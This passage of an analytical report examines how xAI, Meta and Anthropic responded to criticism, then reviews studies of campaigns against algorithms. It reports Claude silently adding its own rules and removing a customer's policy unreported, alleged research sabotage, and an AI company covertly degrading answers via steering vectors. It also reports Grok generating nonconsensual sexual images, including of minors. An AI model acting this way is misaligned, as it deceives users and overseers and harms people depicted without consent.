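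All three used AI models to sort the images. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and the journalists checked a selection. The Center applied its 65 percent to the 4.6 million images Grok posted in those 11 days, which gives about three million. The New York Times arrived at 1.8 million because it counted only women and chose a conservative method.

None of these figures is limited to pictures made without consent. The Center cautioned that it had not examined the original photos, the requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people may have altered photos of themselves, and some of the people shown may not exist.

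Still, most of the sexual images of real people were probably made without their consent. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of posts calling on Grok were replies, nearly all under someone else's post, though this includes people who only wanted a question answered. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined a sample of about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors.

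The estimate for children is rougher because it rests on few images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000, a total that chance alone could move about 20 percent in either direction. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the true number could be lower, and the Center's definition, which included swimwear, may be broader than the legal one. Even the low end of the range, about 19,000 images, would be a very serious failure.

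### Restrictions and government action

The table lists the company's main announcements alongside government actions. Accounts differ by a day or two on some dates, partly because of time zones.

| Date in 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok to prosecutors | |
| 3 January | | Musk says that people who make illegal images will face consequences |
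| 5 January | The British media regulator, Ofcom, sends X a request about the images | |
| 8–9 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says the account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing |
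| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines and Malaysia lift their blocks | xAI promises the Philippines that it will remove certain tools |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X | |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris offices, and the British privacy regulator opens an investigation | |
| 19 March | | By this date, image generation on Grok's website and app is for subscribers only |

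The paywall of 8 January greatly reduced the number of images, but it did not limit what paying users could ask for. Paying users made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and almost all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction". People who did not pay could still use X's edit button or the separate Grok app and website.

On 14 January X said that Grok's account would not make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The company said it was committed to making X "a safe platform for everyone" and had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity, a general reason that did not explain why it had waited.

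### Did criticism or the law move xAI?

xAI did not visibly restrict Grok after the press report of May 2025, and Musk seemed untroubled by the complaints in early January. On 2 January he posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI answered journalists' questions with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

Both January restrictions came after governments had begun to act. The paywall came about a week after the French referral and coincided with the Commission's order to keep documents. By the time X announced its rule on revealing clothing, two countries had blocked Grok, the British prime minister had said all options were on the table, and Ofcom was investigating. The EU had also fined X €120 million over other matters in late 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin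 2025* (2026).

The best evidence that official pressure worked comes from Southeast Asia, where two governments restored access in return for changes to the product. The Philippines lifted its block after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia lifted its own after X announced new safeguards.

Public criticism still very probably mattered, but mainly because it reached people who could fine X or block it. Grok had been altering pictures to undress women since at least May 2025, and governments took their main actions only after the practice became an international scandal. French authorities acted after two members of parliament raised the matter, and Ofcom was responding to complaints.

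It is harder to tell whether the outcry also influenced X directly. Public anger and official pressure grew within the same few days, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the paywall. Either could also explain why X first restricted Grok's public account. Critics could see the images there, and the account was also the part of Grok that the Digital Services Act most clearly covered. AI Forensics thought the law did not cover Grok's website and app.

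### Did the restrictions work?

The restrictions partly worked on X itself. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to under 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. X did not announce its rule on revealing clothing until the end of that period, so it had probably already added some filters without saying so, unless paying users asked for different pictures. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

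Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran a much larger test. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected about two million public conversations by checking Grok's most recent replies at random times. About 50,000 of these contained an image made by Grok that they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those conversations as containing a sexualised image of a real person that a user had explicitly requested. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the roughly 50,000. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user appeared to be asking for a picture of themselves, and leaving these out lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

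The 53 percent and 3 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that the problem shrank. Bouchaud counted everyone in minimal clothing, whether or not the person was real or had agreed, while the Delft team counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. The true rate may be higher than 3 percent, because the researchers checked only 100 of the roughly 47,000 conversations that the model had not flagged. If one in every hundred of those 47,000 was a missed case, the total would rise by about 470.

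The researchers also found that nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could have suspended those accounts without redesigning anything. Only about 5 percent of the cases involved a request to put someone in swimwear, the example X had chosen for its announcement, while 28 percent involved a request for a particular sexualised costume, such as a bunny or maid outfit. The researchers had no comparable figures from before the restrictions, but one would expect this pattern if X had blocked the most notorious request and done less about similar ones.

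The restrictions on Grok's website and app came later and were incomplete. In June 2026, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then xAI was part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX told investors that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

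### The EU's ban on nudification

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of an EU ban on AI "nudification" that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

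The ban covers apps built to undress people and also general image tools sold without reasonable safeguards against that use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. Such a rule would have been directly relevant to Grok, which produced the pictures without users needing any special tricks.

The Grok affair probably contributed a lot to this law. The European Commission had proposed the wider package, which mostly simplifies and delays AI rules, before the surge of images. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members of the parliament wanted to introduce the ban. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, four months after the scandal. Some members might have wanted a ban anyway, since nudification apps had existed for years.

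The new law may miss much of what people complained about in January. Many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, and it is uncertain whether these would count as images of "intimate parts". AI Forensics had warned that laws confined to explicit content overlook other abuse, such as pictures altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. The Commission's guidelines could settle some of this, but they are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

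Enforcement has started slowly. A day after the ban began, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper system for enforcing it. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished applying the old one. The Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December, more than ten months after it began.

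### Three days of tagging strangers

Meta released Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant, on 7 July 2026. Users could name a public Instagram account in a request, and the model would use that account's photos to put the person into a new image. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that this worked with any adult's public account.

Meta included public Instagram accounts by default. According to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Muse Image Explained*, people who objected had to find a switch under "Sharing and reuse" in Instagram's settings. Meta did not tell them when someone used their photos, according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), so many of them would not have known to opt out. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns*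 (2026), adds that opting out did not remove images people had already made.

Some coverage confused this with AI training. The News International's *Meta scraps AI image feature after privacy backlash* (2026) said that Muse Image had enabled the use of people's content for training, but the disputed function looked up a person's photos when someone asked for a picture. The difference affects the remedy, because Meta could stop the lookups at once, while a company can't easily remove a photo's influence from a model it has already trained.

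SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and CAA, a large talent agency, quickly protested, according to Lindsay (2026), in *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*. The actor Hannah Einbinder criticised the default and urged people to turn the function off. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that the Australian MP Allegra Spender said she was "really worried" and opted out. The critics' main complaint was that Meta should have asked people before using their faces, rather than leaving them to opt out.

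Meta removed the function on 10 July, a little over three days after announcing it. In a note added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had intended to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had heard feedback that the function "missed the mark". Meta credited its critics, but it didn't concede that it needed people's consent in advance.

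The criticism very probably caused this withdrawal. Meta's explanation and the timing both support this, and the reports from that week mention no investigation or national block. Legal risk may have been a lesser factor. Actors with agents and a union are more likely than most people to sue over the use of their faces, and Meta had just seen how much trouble X had with officials over altered pictures.

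Meta removed only the ability to tag Instagram accounts. Muse Image stayed in Meta AI, in Instagram Stories and in WhatsApp chats in some countries, and Meta continued with its plans to offer it to advertisers. Users could still upload existing photos, presumably including a stranger's picture saved from Instagram. Removing tagging made this less convenient, and Meta no longer openly invited people to do it, but the change did not give people control over every picture of themselves.

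### Why Meta acted sooner

xAI was slow to respond, and slower than Meta, even though Grok had done more harm. Grok had made sexualised pictures of children, and women were publicly begging for images of themselves to be removed, while critics of Muse Image mostly objected to what strangers might do with it. The severity of the Grok images helps explain why so many governments intervened.

The value of each function to its company explains more. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Grok's looser limits were also a selling point, and the paywall gave people who wanted to edit images a reason to subscribe. For Meta, tagging an Instagram account was one of several ways to use a new product. Fortune (2026) described the release as part of Meta's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic,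 and Meta could continue that effort without the tagging.

Meta's problem was also easier to fix, because it could remove a single function that was three days old. X wanted to keep a general editing tool and block only its abusive uses, which is difficult because a request to change someone's clothes or pose may be harmless or degrading depending on the photo and on earlier requests. X could still have stopped the harm by switching off image editing on Grok's public account while it built better filters, though it would have lost traffic and perhaps subscribers.

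xAI's decision not to do so fits its management's attitude. Musk had promoted the trend with a picture of himself, and on 10 January he accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". After presenting the complaints as an attack on free speech, he would have found it awkward to give in to them. Meta's managers had not taken such a position, and they had withdrawn the Galactica demo even more quickly in 2022.

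The two companies also heard from different people. Bouchaud found that only 6 percent of Grok's images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, who had little sway over X. The actors and agents who objected to Muse Image spoke for some of the people whose posts attract others to Instagram. These people could have avoided the function by making their accounts private, but the public would then have been unable to see their photos on Instagram.

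## Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would deliberately give weaker help with some AI research without telling the user. About two days later, after many complaints, the company apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it in place. Unlike the women whose pictures Grok had altered, who could see what had happened to them, a researcher who received a weakened answer would probably never have known. Critics learned of the practice only because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card. In November users accused a later version, Fable 5.2, of secretly sabotaging their research.

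### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Most of these safeguards were visible to users. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered the flagged request, and the user saw a notice.

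Anthropic treated requests about building advanced language models differently. Under the original card, the safeguards on these requests would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would answer the requests itself, but less well. The safeguards covered work such as the systems that feed text to a new model in its first and largest stage of training, the software that spreads training across many chips, and chip design. Anthropic has since revised the card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage.

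The passage named several ways of doing this:

- **Prompt modification** changes the user's request, or the instructions around it, before the model reads it.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal calculations. The model represents text as long lists of numbers. If one such list is *h*, the company can add another list, *v*, multiplied by a strength *a*, so that the model continues from *h + av*. If *v* corresponds to superficial answers, a larger *a* makes the answer more superficial.
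- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of weights that alter the model's behaviour. A company can apply them to some requests and leave the main model unchanged.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Outsiders could not check this estimate. The traffic figure is also an average across all customers, and people who build language models for a living would have triggered the limit far more often.

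### Anthropic's reasons

In the original passage, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also quotes, Anthropic said it imposed the limits because it feared that Claude would help other developers build powerful systems as risky as its own but with weaker safeguards. It said it was still uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people who are willing to break it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later described foreign adversaries as its main target.

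Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists, especially the senior ones. This is in some tension with the safety argument but doesn't contradict it, because a tool can speed up research without replacing anyone. It does leave open how much help a rival would have gained.

The risks Anthropic assessed in the card also included the possibility that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers without anyone instructing it to. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between this concern and a safeguard that deliberately weakened such research. The cases differ because Anthropic chose the safeguard and disclosed that it existed, but a researcher who received a poor answer could not have told whether the safeguard or Claude acting on its own had caused it.

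### Deception and unreliable results

Complaints began within hours of the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). They came from open-source researchers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed approach, but also from safety experts who usually sided with the company.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models and writes Interconnects, objected most strongly to the secrecy. He found the cybersecurity and biology safeguards frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them, because users were notified when the safeguards were triggered. He called a model that became less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He also worried that the next step might be a model silently manipulating a workplace whose use of AI it classified as unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had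 not done this.

The secrecy was a particular problem for research. If a scientist asks Fable 5 to write code for a new training method and the method fails, the scientist would normally suspect the idea or a bug. With a hidden limit, the safeguard could also have made the code worse, and the scientist might abandon a good idea because of it. Users also have reason to doubt the answers to requests that never triggered the safeguard, since they can't tell which ones did. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field.

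Mowshowitz illustrated this harm with rough, hypothetical numbers. If the hidden safeguard affected 0.03 percent of requests but people worried about it in 3 percent, the worry would do more damage than a visible safeguard that affected 0.3 percent. In a million requests, the hidden safeguard would weaken 300 answers and worry users 30,000 times, while the visible one would openly switch 3,000 requests to a model that was still very good. The argument holds for a wide range of numbers.

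Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested on X that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The published rule covered the development of frontier language models, so it should not have affected most medical research. But a medical researcher could not have confirmed from Fable's answers that their work was unaffected.

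### Competition and concentrated power

Critics also doubted Anthropic's motive. Lambert called the hidden safeguard a market entrenchment tactic that the company had mixed with reasonable safety policies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Goldman reported that Ball wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His criticism probably hurt Anthropic more than a habitual opponent's would have, because he supported the company's other new safeguards, according to Mowshowitz.

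There is some evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. It linked the safeguard to its ban on building competing models, and a heading in the revised system card still refers to "competitive use safeguards". The safety concern may also have been sincere. A rule that slows rivals serves both purposes, so it isn't evidence of which mattered more. Mowshowitz thought either motive was a legitimate reason to restrict a product, but he criticised Anthropic for presenting the measure purely as a matter of safety.

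Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the technology would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. His argument does not depend on Anthropic's motive, but if the aim was to slow dangerous development, the rule exempted the leading company. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own precautions more than other people's, but its competitors could say the same about theirs.

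Lambert had a related concern about who would be left to study AI. He accepted that the limit would affect few people, but those people included researchers outside the largest companies, and he considered these researchers' work crucial for safety.

### The reversal

Anthropic gave way and told WIRED and Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Dent (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* on 11 June, two days after the release.

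*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a fuller explanation from the company's account for developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had allowed the company to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

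The reasoning is partly sound. An attacker who sees a switch learns that the last wording triggered the classifier, and can rephrase the request until the switching stops. To make this harder, the company has to catch more variations, including many harmless ones. Hiding the result removes that clue. But Anthropic had announced the practice, so a well-funded rival knew to look for it and could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models. Hiding the limits would have worked better against a small laboratory without the time or money for such tests, although Anthropic had less reason to fear one.

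On 11 June Anthropic also revised the system card and added a dated changelog of corrections, which recorded changes to both the safeguard and its description. Anthropic would now treat requests about frontier AI development the same way as those about biology. In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over.

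The criticism very probably caused this change. The change came within two days and addressed the main complaint, and the accounts from that week mention no regulator or lawsuit. Lambert had asked in his first post why Anthropic did not simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and the company then did so. Anthropic already had the tools for this, and it could satisfy the complaint without giving up the restriction. Many of the critics used Claude in their work and could have moved to a competitor, and Anthropic would have had reason to take that risk seriously because it was preparing to sell shares.

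### What the critics won

Anthropic responded to the criticism by redesigning the restriction to make it visible and updating its documentation, but kept the restriction in place. The revised card repeats the original safety argument and lists the same examples of restricted work. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

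Other critics differed over whether the change was enough. According to Mowshowitz, Ball accepted that Anthropic had done the right thing once it understood how much people cared. Mowshowitz himself praised the company for reversing itself without first defending the mistake. Lambert added a note to his post that credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern, but he said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Howard's objection remained, because rivals still couldn't use the best model for this work, even though they would now be told so.

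Making the safeguard visible also had a drawback, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some people whose harmless requests would have passed the narrower hidden safeguard may therefore have been given the older model. Most researchers would probably still prefer the visible safeguard, because they can rephrase a request or use another company's model once they know what has happened.

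### Disclosure and the criticism it provokes

Users found the faults in Google Photos and Twitter's cropping by using the products. In June 2026, people objected to what a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card said. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the paragraph. Anthropic might have avoided the dispute, at least for a while, by leaving it out, so companies could conclude that a detailed system card is a liability.

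If Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard, an employee could have revealed it later, or researchers could have found it by comparing models. Anthropic would then have had to explain why it had hidden both the weakened answers and the policy. Disclosure exposed the mistake early enough for the company to correct it after two days. If the safeguard had been discovered months later, people who had relied on Fable 5 would have had many more results to doubt.

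Anthropic explained the visible classifiers in its launch post but disclosed the hidden limit only in the system card. Mowshowitz thought that burying it there had damaged trust further. Some anger was probably unavoidable, but if Anthropic had announced the limit prominently, it would not have been accused of hoping that nobody would notice.

Anthropic got little lasting credit for its openness. In November, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) called the June safeguards "undisclosed", although the company had published them on the day of the release. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden version as current, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew it. Screenshots of the outdated card were also circulating on social media that week, and the changelog helps only readers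 who open the revised document.

### The accusations against Fable 5.2

For a time, Anthropic repeated its promise to make the limits visible. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said in the system card that an older model would take over for a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development, and that the safeguards would not covertly alter answers. Anthropic also promised on a support page that "all fallbacks are transparent", according to *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026).

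Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Schirano had built a tool called DoNotSabotage that sent such work to rival models instead. Many Reddit users said they had noticed the same behavior from Claude.

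*Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another developer, who posts as Astropulse, showed a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps beside one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also asked Gemini to audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

This is weak evidence of sabotage. One project can go badly for many reasons, and an AI model asked to look for deliberate harm may describe an ordinary bad choice as deliberate. Claude's admissions are weak evidence too. Schirano said Claude would concede "it was a mistake", but Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that a model will almost always apologise, even for a good decision. That remark comes from Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026), an AI-written satirical article whose quotations call for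 some caution.

The June affair made these suspicions more believable. Mowshowitz had warned then that people would suspect sabotage whenever Claude's machine learning work looked strange. Users now knew that Anthropic had once secretly weakened answers, and a denial could not easily reassure them because they would not see a hidden safeguard if there were one.

### Anthropic's denial

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied to Schirano the next day that the company did not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when someone uses the model. But he said Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. His example was work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train and run AI models. Arbus said the limit left Fable 5.2 about as capable as Opus 5.5 in these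 areas.

On 27 November he answered the wider complaints, writing that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that the hidden safeguards of June had lasted only for the first two days. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task. He said that users could ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was trying to reduce the problem in future models.

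One disputed case fits this description, though it did not involve language model research. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He said Claude agreed to a policy about race, later removed it under a rule of its own and did not report the removal. Many people will sympathise with Claude's objection to the product. But if his account is accurate, Claude secretly changed a customer's work, and the customer needed to know about it, whether or not Anthropic had intended the change.

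Other complaints may have arisen because the model simply failed to do the work. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of the research tests in Anthropic's system card. A user could easily mistake this for sabotage. But the figure doesn't show why the model quit, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the limits in training.

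Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving Fable 5.2 the same tasks many times with different descriptions. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A hidden safeguard during use | Worse answers when the user describes the task as frontier AI development |
| Skills limited in training | Equally weak answers under any description, at about the level of Opus 5.5 |
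| Overcaution | Problems mainly in long tasks, after Claude has made a rule for itself |
| Ordinary mistakes | Similar errors in work unrelated to AI |

Several of these could be true at once. The complaints that spread in November mostly described single projects, which can't distinguish between them.

### A limit without a notice

Anthropic's June promise was too narrow to cover the limit on Fable 5.2's training. The company had agreed to tell users when a safeguard passed their request to another model. If training has left a model worse at kernel work, no classifier intervenes and the same model answers as well as it can, so nothing triggers a notice.

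This is a real difference from the original safeguard. In June, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 give worse answers than it could to selected requests. Every company decides which skills to develop in a model, and customers don't expect a warning about each one it neglected. Mowshowitz had argued in June that all AI companies already inhibit some kinds of output in ways that users can't see. A limit in training also doesn't flag harmless requests by mistake, as a classifier does, but it weakens kernel work for everyone, including a hospital that only wants its scanning software to run faster.

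Customers still need to know what the model is bad at. Someone who chooses Fable 5.2 because it is Anthropic's strongest public model will reasonably expect it to beat Opus 5.5 at most technical work. Wright quotes one user who complained that people could discover the limit only from their results or the damage afterwards. The user also doubted that Anthropic could restrict a few skills without harming others, given the company's own warnings that researchers understand little about what happens inside these models. That doubt is reasonable, but outsiders can test it by measuring Fable 5.2 on related skills.

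Anthropic did disclose the limit, but in general terms. According to Barlark, Breunig pointed to a statement that in Fable 5.2 the company "took steps to limit advances in the specific research capabilities" that could most directly speed up AI development. Arbus's comments confirm the substance of this statement. The quoted words do not mention kernels or compare the model with Opus 5.5. Arbus gave both details on X 16 days after the release, in reply to a complaint.

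The June passage had been more informative, since it named the restricted subjects, the methods and the expected share of traffic. Anthropic may have become vaguer because of the reaction to that passage, or a limit in training may be harder to describe. The company could have answered most of the practical questions without removing the limit by listing the weakened skills, with test scores beside those of Opus 5.5.

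The November complaints had much less effect than those in June. Anthropic explained itself and promised to work on overcaution, but Wright's 30 November report mentions no change to Fable 5.2. In June, critics had quoted the company's own policy, and Anthropic could fix the part they most disliked with a system it already had. In November, they accused it of something it denied, using evidence that was hard to interpret, and the limit it admitted was part of the trained model.

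Wright also reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the delay to work on security and alignment, so it was probably not a response to the complaints. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one. This addresses Howard's objection only slightly, because it restricts the company's own use of its best models for just two weeks.

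## What studies of many cases show about why companies respond

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 within two days of the complaints in June 2026, but it did not change Fable 5.2 after the complaints in November. Almost any difference between these two disputes could explain the outcomes, so researchers have looked for patterns in larger collections of cases, two of them about AI and others about boycotts of companies in general. The most consistent finding is that publicity makes companies more likely to respond. None of these studies can show how often criticism succeeds, because they mostly cover disputes that had already attracted some public attention.

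### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns to make organisations stop building or using an algorithm. They gathered cases from earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, web searches and conversations with activists and academics. They made an extra effort to find cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 that covered a range of subjects and had enough public documents to reconstruct what happened, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. By the time they wrote, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems in at least one place.

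The collection includes Twitter's photo cropping, Zoom's virtual backgrounds and Galactica. But only six of the 40 systems were online platforms or chatbots. Most of the others were systems that governments, police forces, hospitals or employers used on people, such as software that cut disabled people's home care hours in Arkansas.

The researchers made a timeline of each case and found that most campaigns went through some or all of six phases. In the discovery phase, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence by testing the system or requesting official records. In dissemination, they take the complaint to a wider audience, and in dialogue, they argue with the system's owner. In the decision phase, the owner or a government decides whether to repair, keep or abandon the system. The sixth phase, death, is the aftermath of abandonment. The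 phases can overlap or repeat, and the researchers did not intend them as instructions for campaigners.

Most of the phases occurred within a week in the case of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people worried about food and their bodies. In May 2023 NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice president of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment when other users objected. Two days after the screenshots appeared, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

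A similar process took three and a half years in Pittsburgh. The city began testing software that predicted where crimes would happen in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, when the university researchers involved published a paper. Students requested records and later started a petition, which 3,600 people signed. The city said in June 2020 that the test had ended, and the council banned predictive policing that September. Protests over George Floyd's murder also took place that summer, so the students' campaign was probably not the only cause.

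Abandoning a system did not always end its use. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, another crime-prediction program, its maker changed its own name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Owners also rarely reopened decisions that an abandoned system had already made. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they withdrew an algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

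### What made abandonment easier

Johnson and colleagues compared systems that organisations dropped within days with others that lasted for months or years, and identified seven factors that seemed to affect the outcome.

| Factor | What made abandonment likelier or quicker |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected used the product themselves and knew it was there |
| Purpose | The owner stated a clear aim, which critics could then challenge |
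| Dependence | Few other systems or routines relied on the algorithm |
| Public notice | People learned about the algorithm early, sometimes before its launch |
| Access | Outsiders could test it |
| Visibility | The criticism spread widely online or reached the press |
| Regulation | Lawmakers were willing to ban that kind of system outright |

Several of these factors often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Tessa was a consumer product that ran on its own, anyone could test it, and the screenshots spread quickly. What happened to it fits at least four rows of the table equally well. The researchers write that highly visible cases were "significantly" more likely to get a timely response, but they report no statistical test, and 40 varied cases would be too few to separate the effects of seven factors.

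Their evidence that visibility matters comes more from the order of events in particular cases. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software that screened reports of child abuse. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published an article about the software, and a US senator had contacted the department in between. The article and the senator very likely both influenced the decision.

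Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned systems. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, the lawyers who challenged an algorithm for setting disabled people's care budgets spent about 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, before securing a settlement. Public criticism takes much less time and money, which helps explain why people try it even when they doubt it will work.

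Owners seldom explained their decisions in public. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts influenced some of these decisions, but they worked from published documents and could not check this.

### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

The researchers used a purposive sample, meaning they chose cases for what they could learn from them, not at random. Because they were looking for abandoned systems, the 60 percent share (24 of 40) is not the chance that a campaign will succeed. Adding 40 systems that were still in use would have lowered the share to 30 percent without making any campaign less effective.

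Selection can also distort comparisons within a sample. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 100 loud campaigns succeed, but only ten of 100 quiet ones do. A database records every loud campaign. It also records all ten quiet successes, because product withdrawals make news, but only ten of the 90 quiet failures. The success rate in the database would be 40 percent for loud campaigns and 50 percent for quiet ones, so a reader might conclude that publicity hurts a campaign's chances. Real incident databases depend heavily on press reports.

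### What followed 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of AI controversies. They counted what happened after each incident, which could include several responses.

| Response | Incidents | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51 |
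| Investigation | 357 | 34 |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17 |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11 |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11 |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11 |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9 |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7 |
| Compensation | 65 | 6 |
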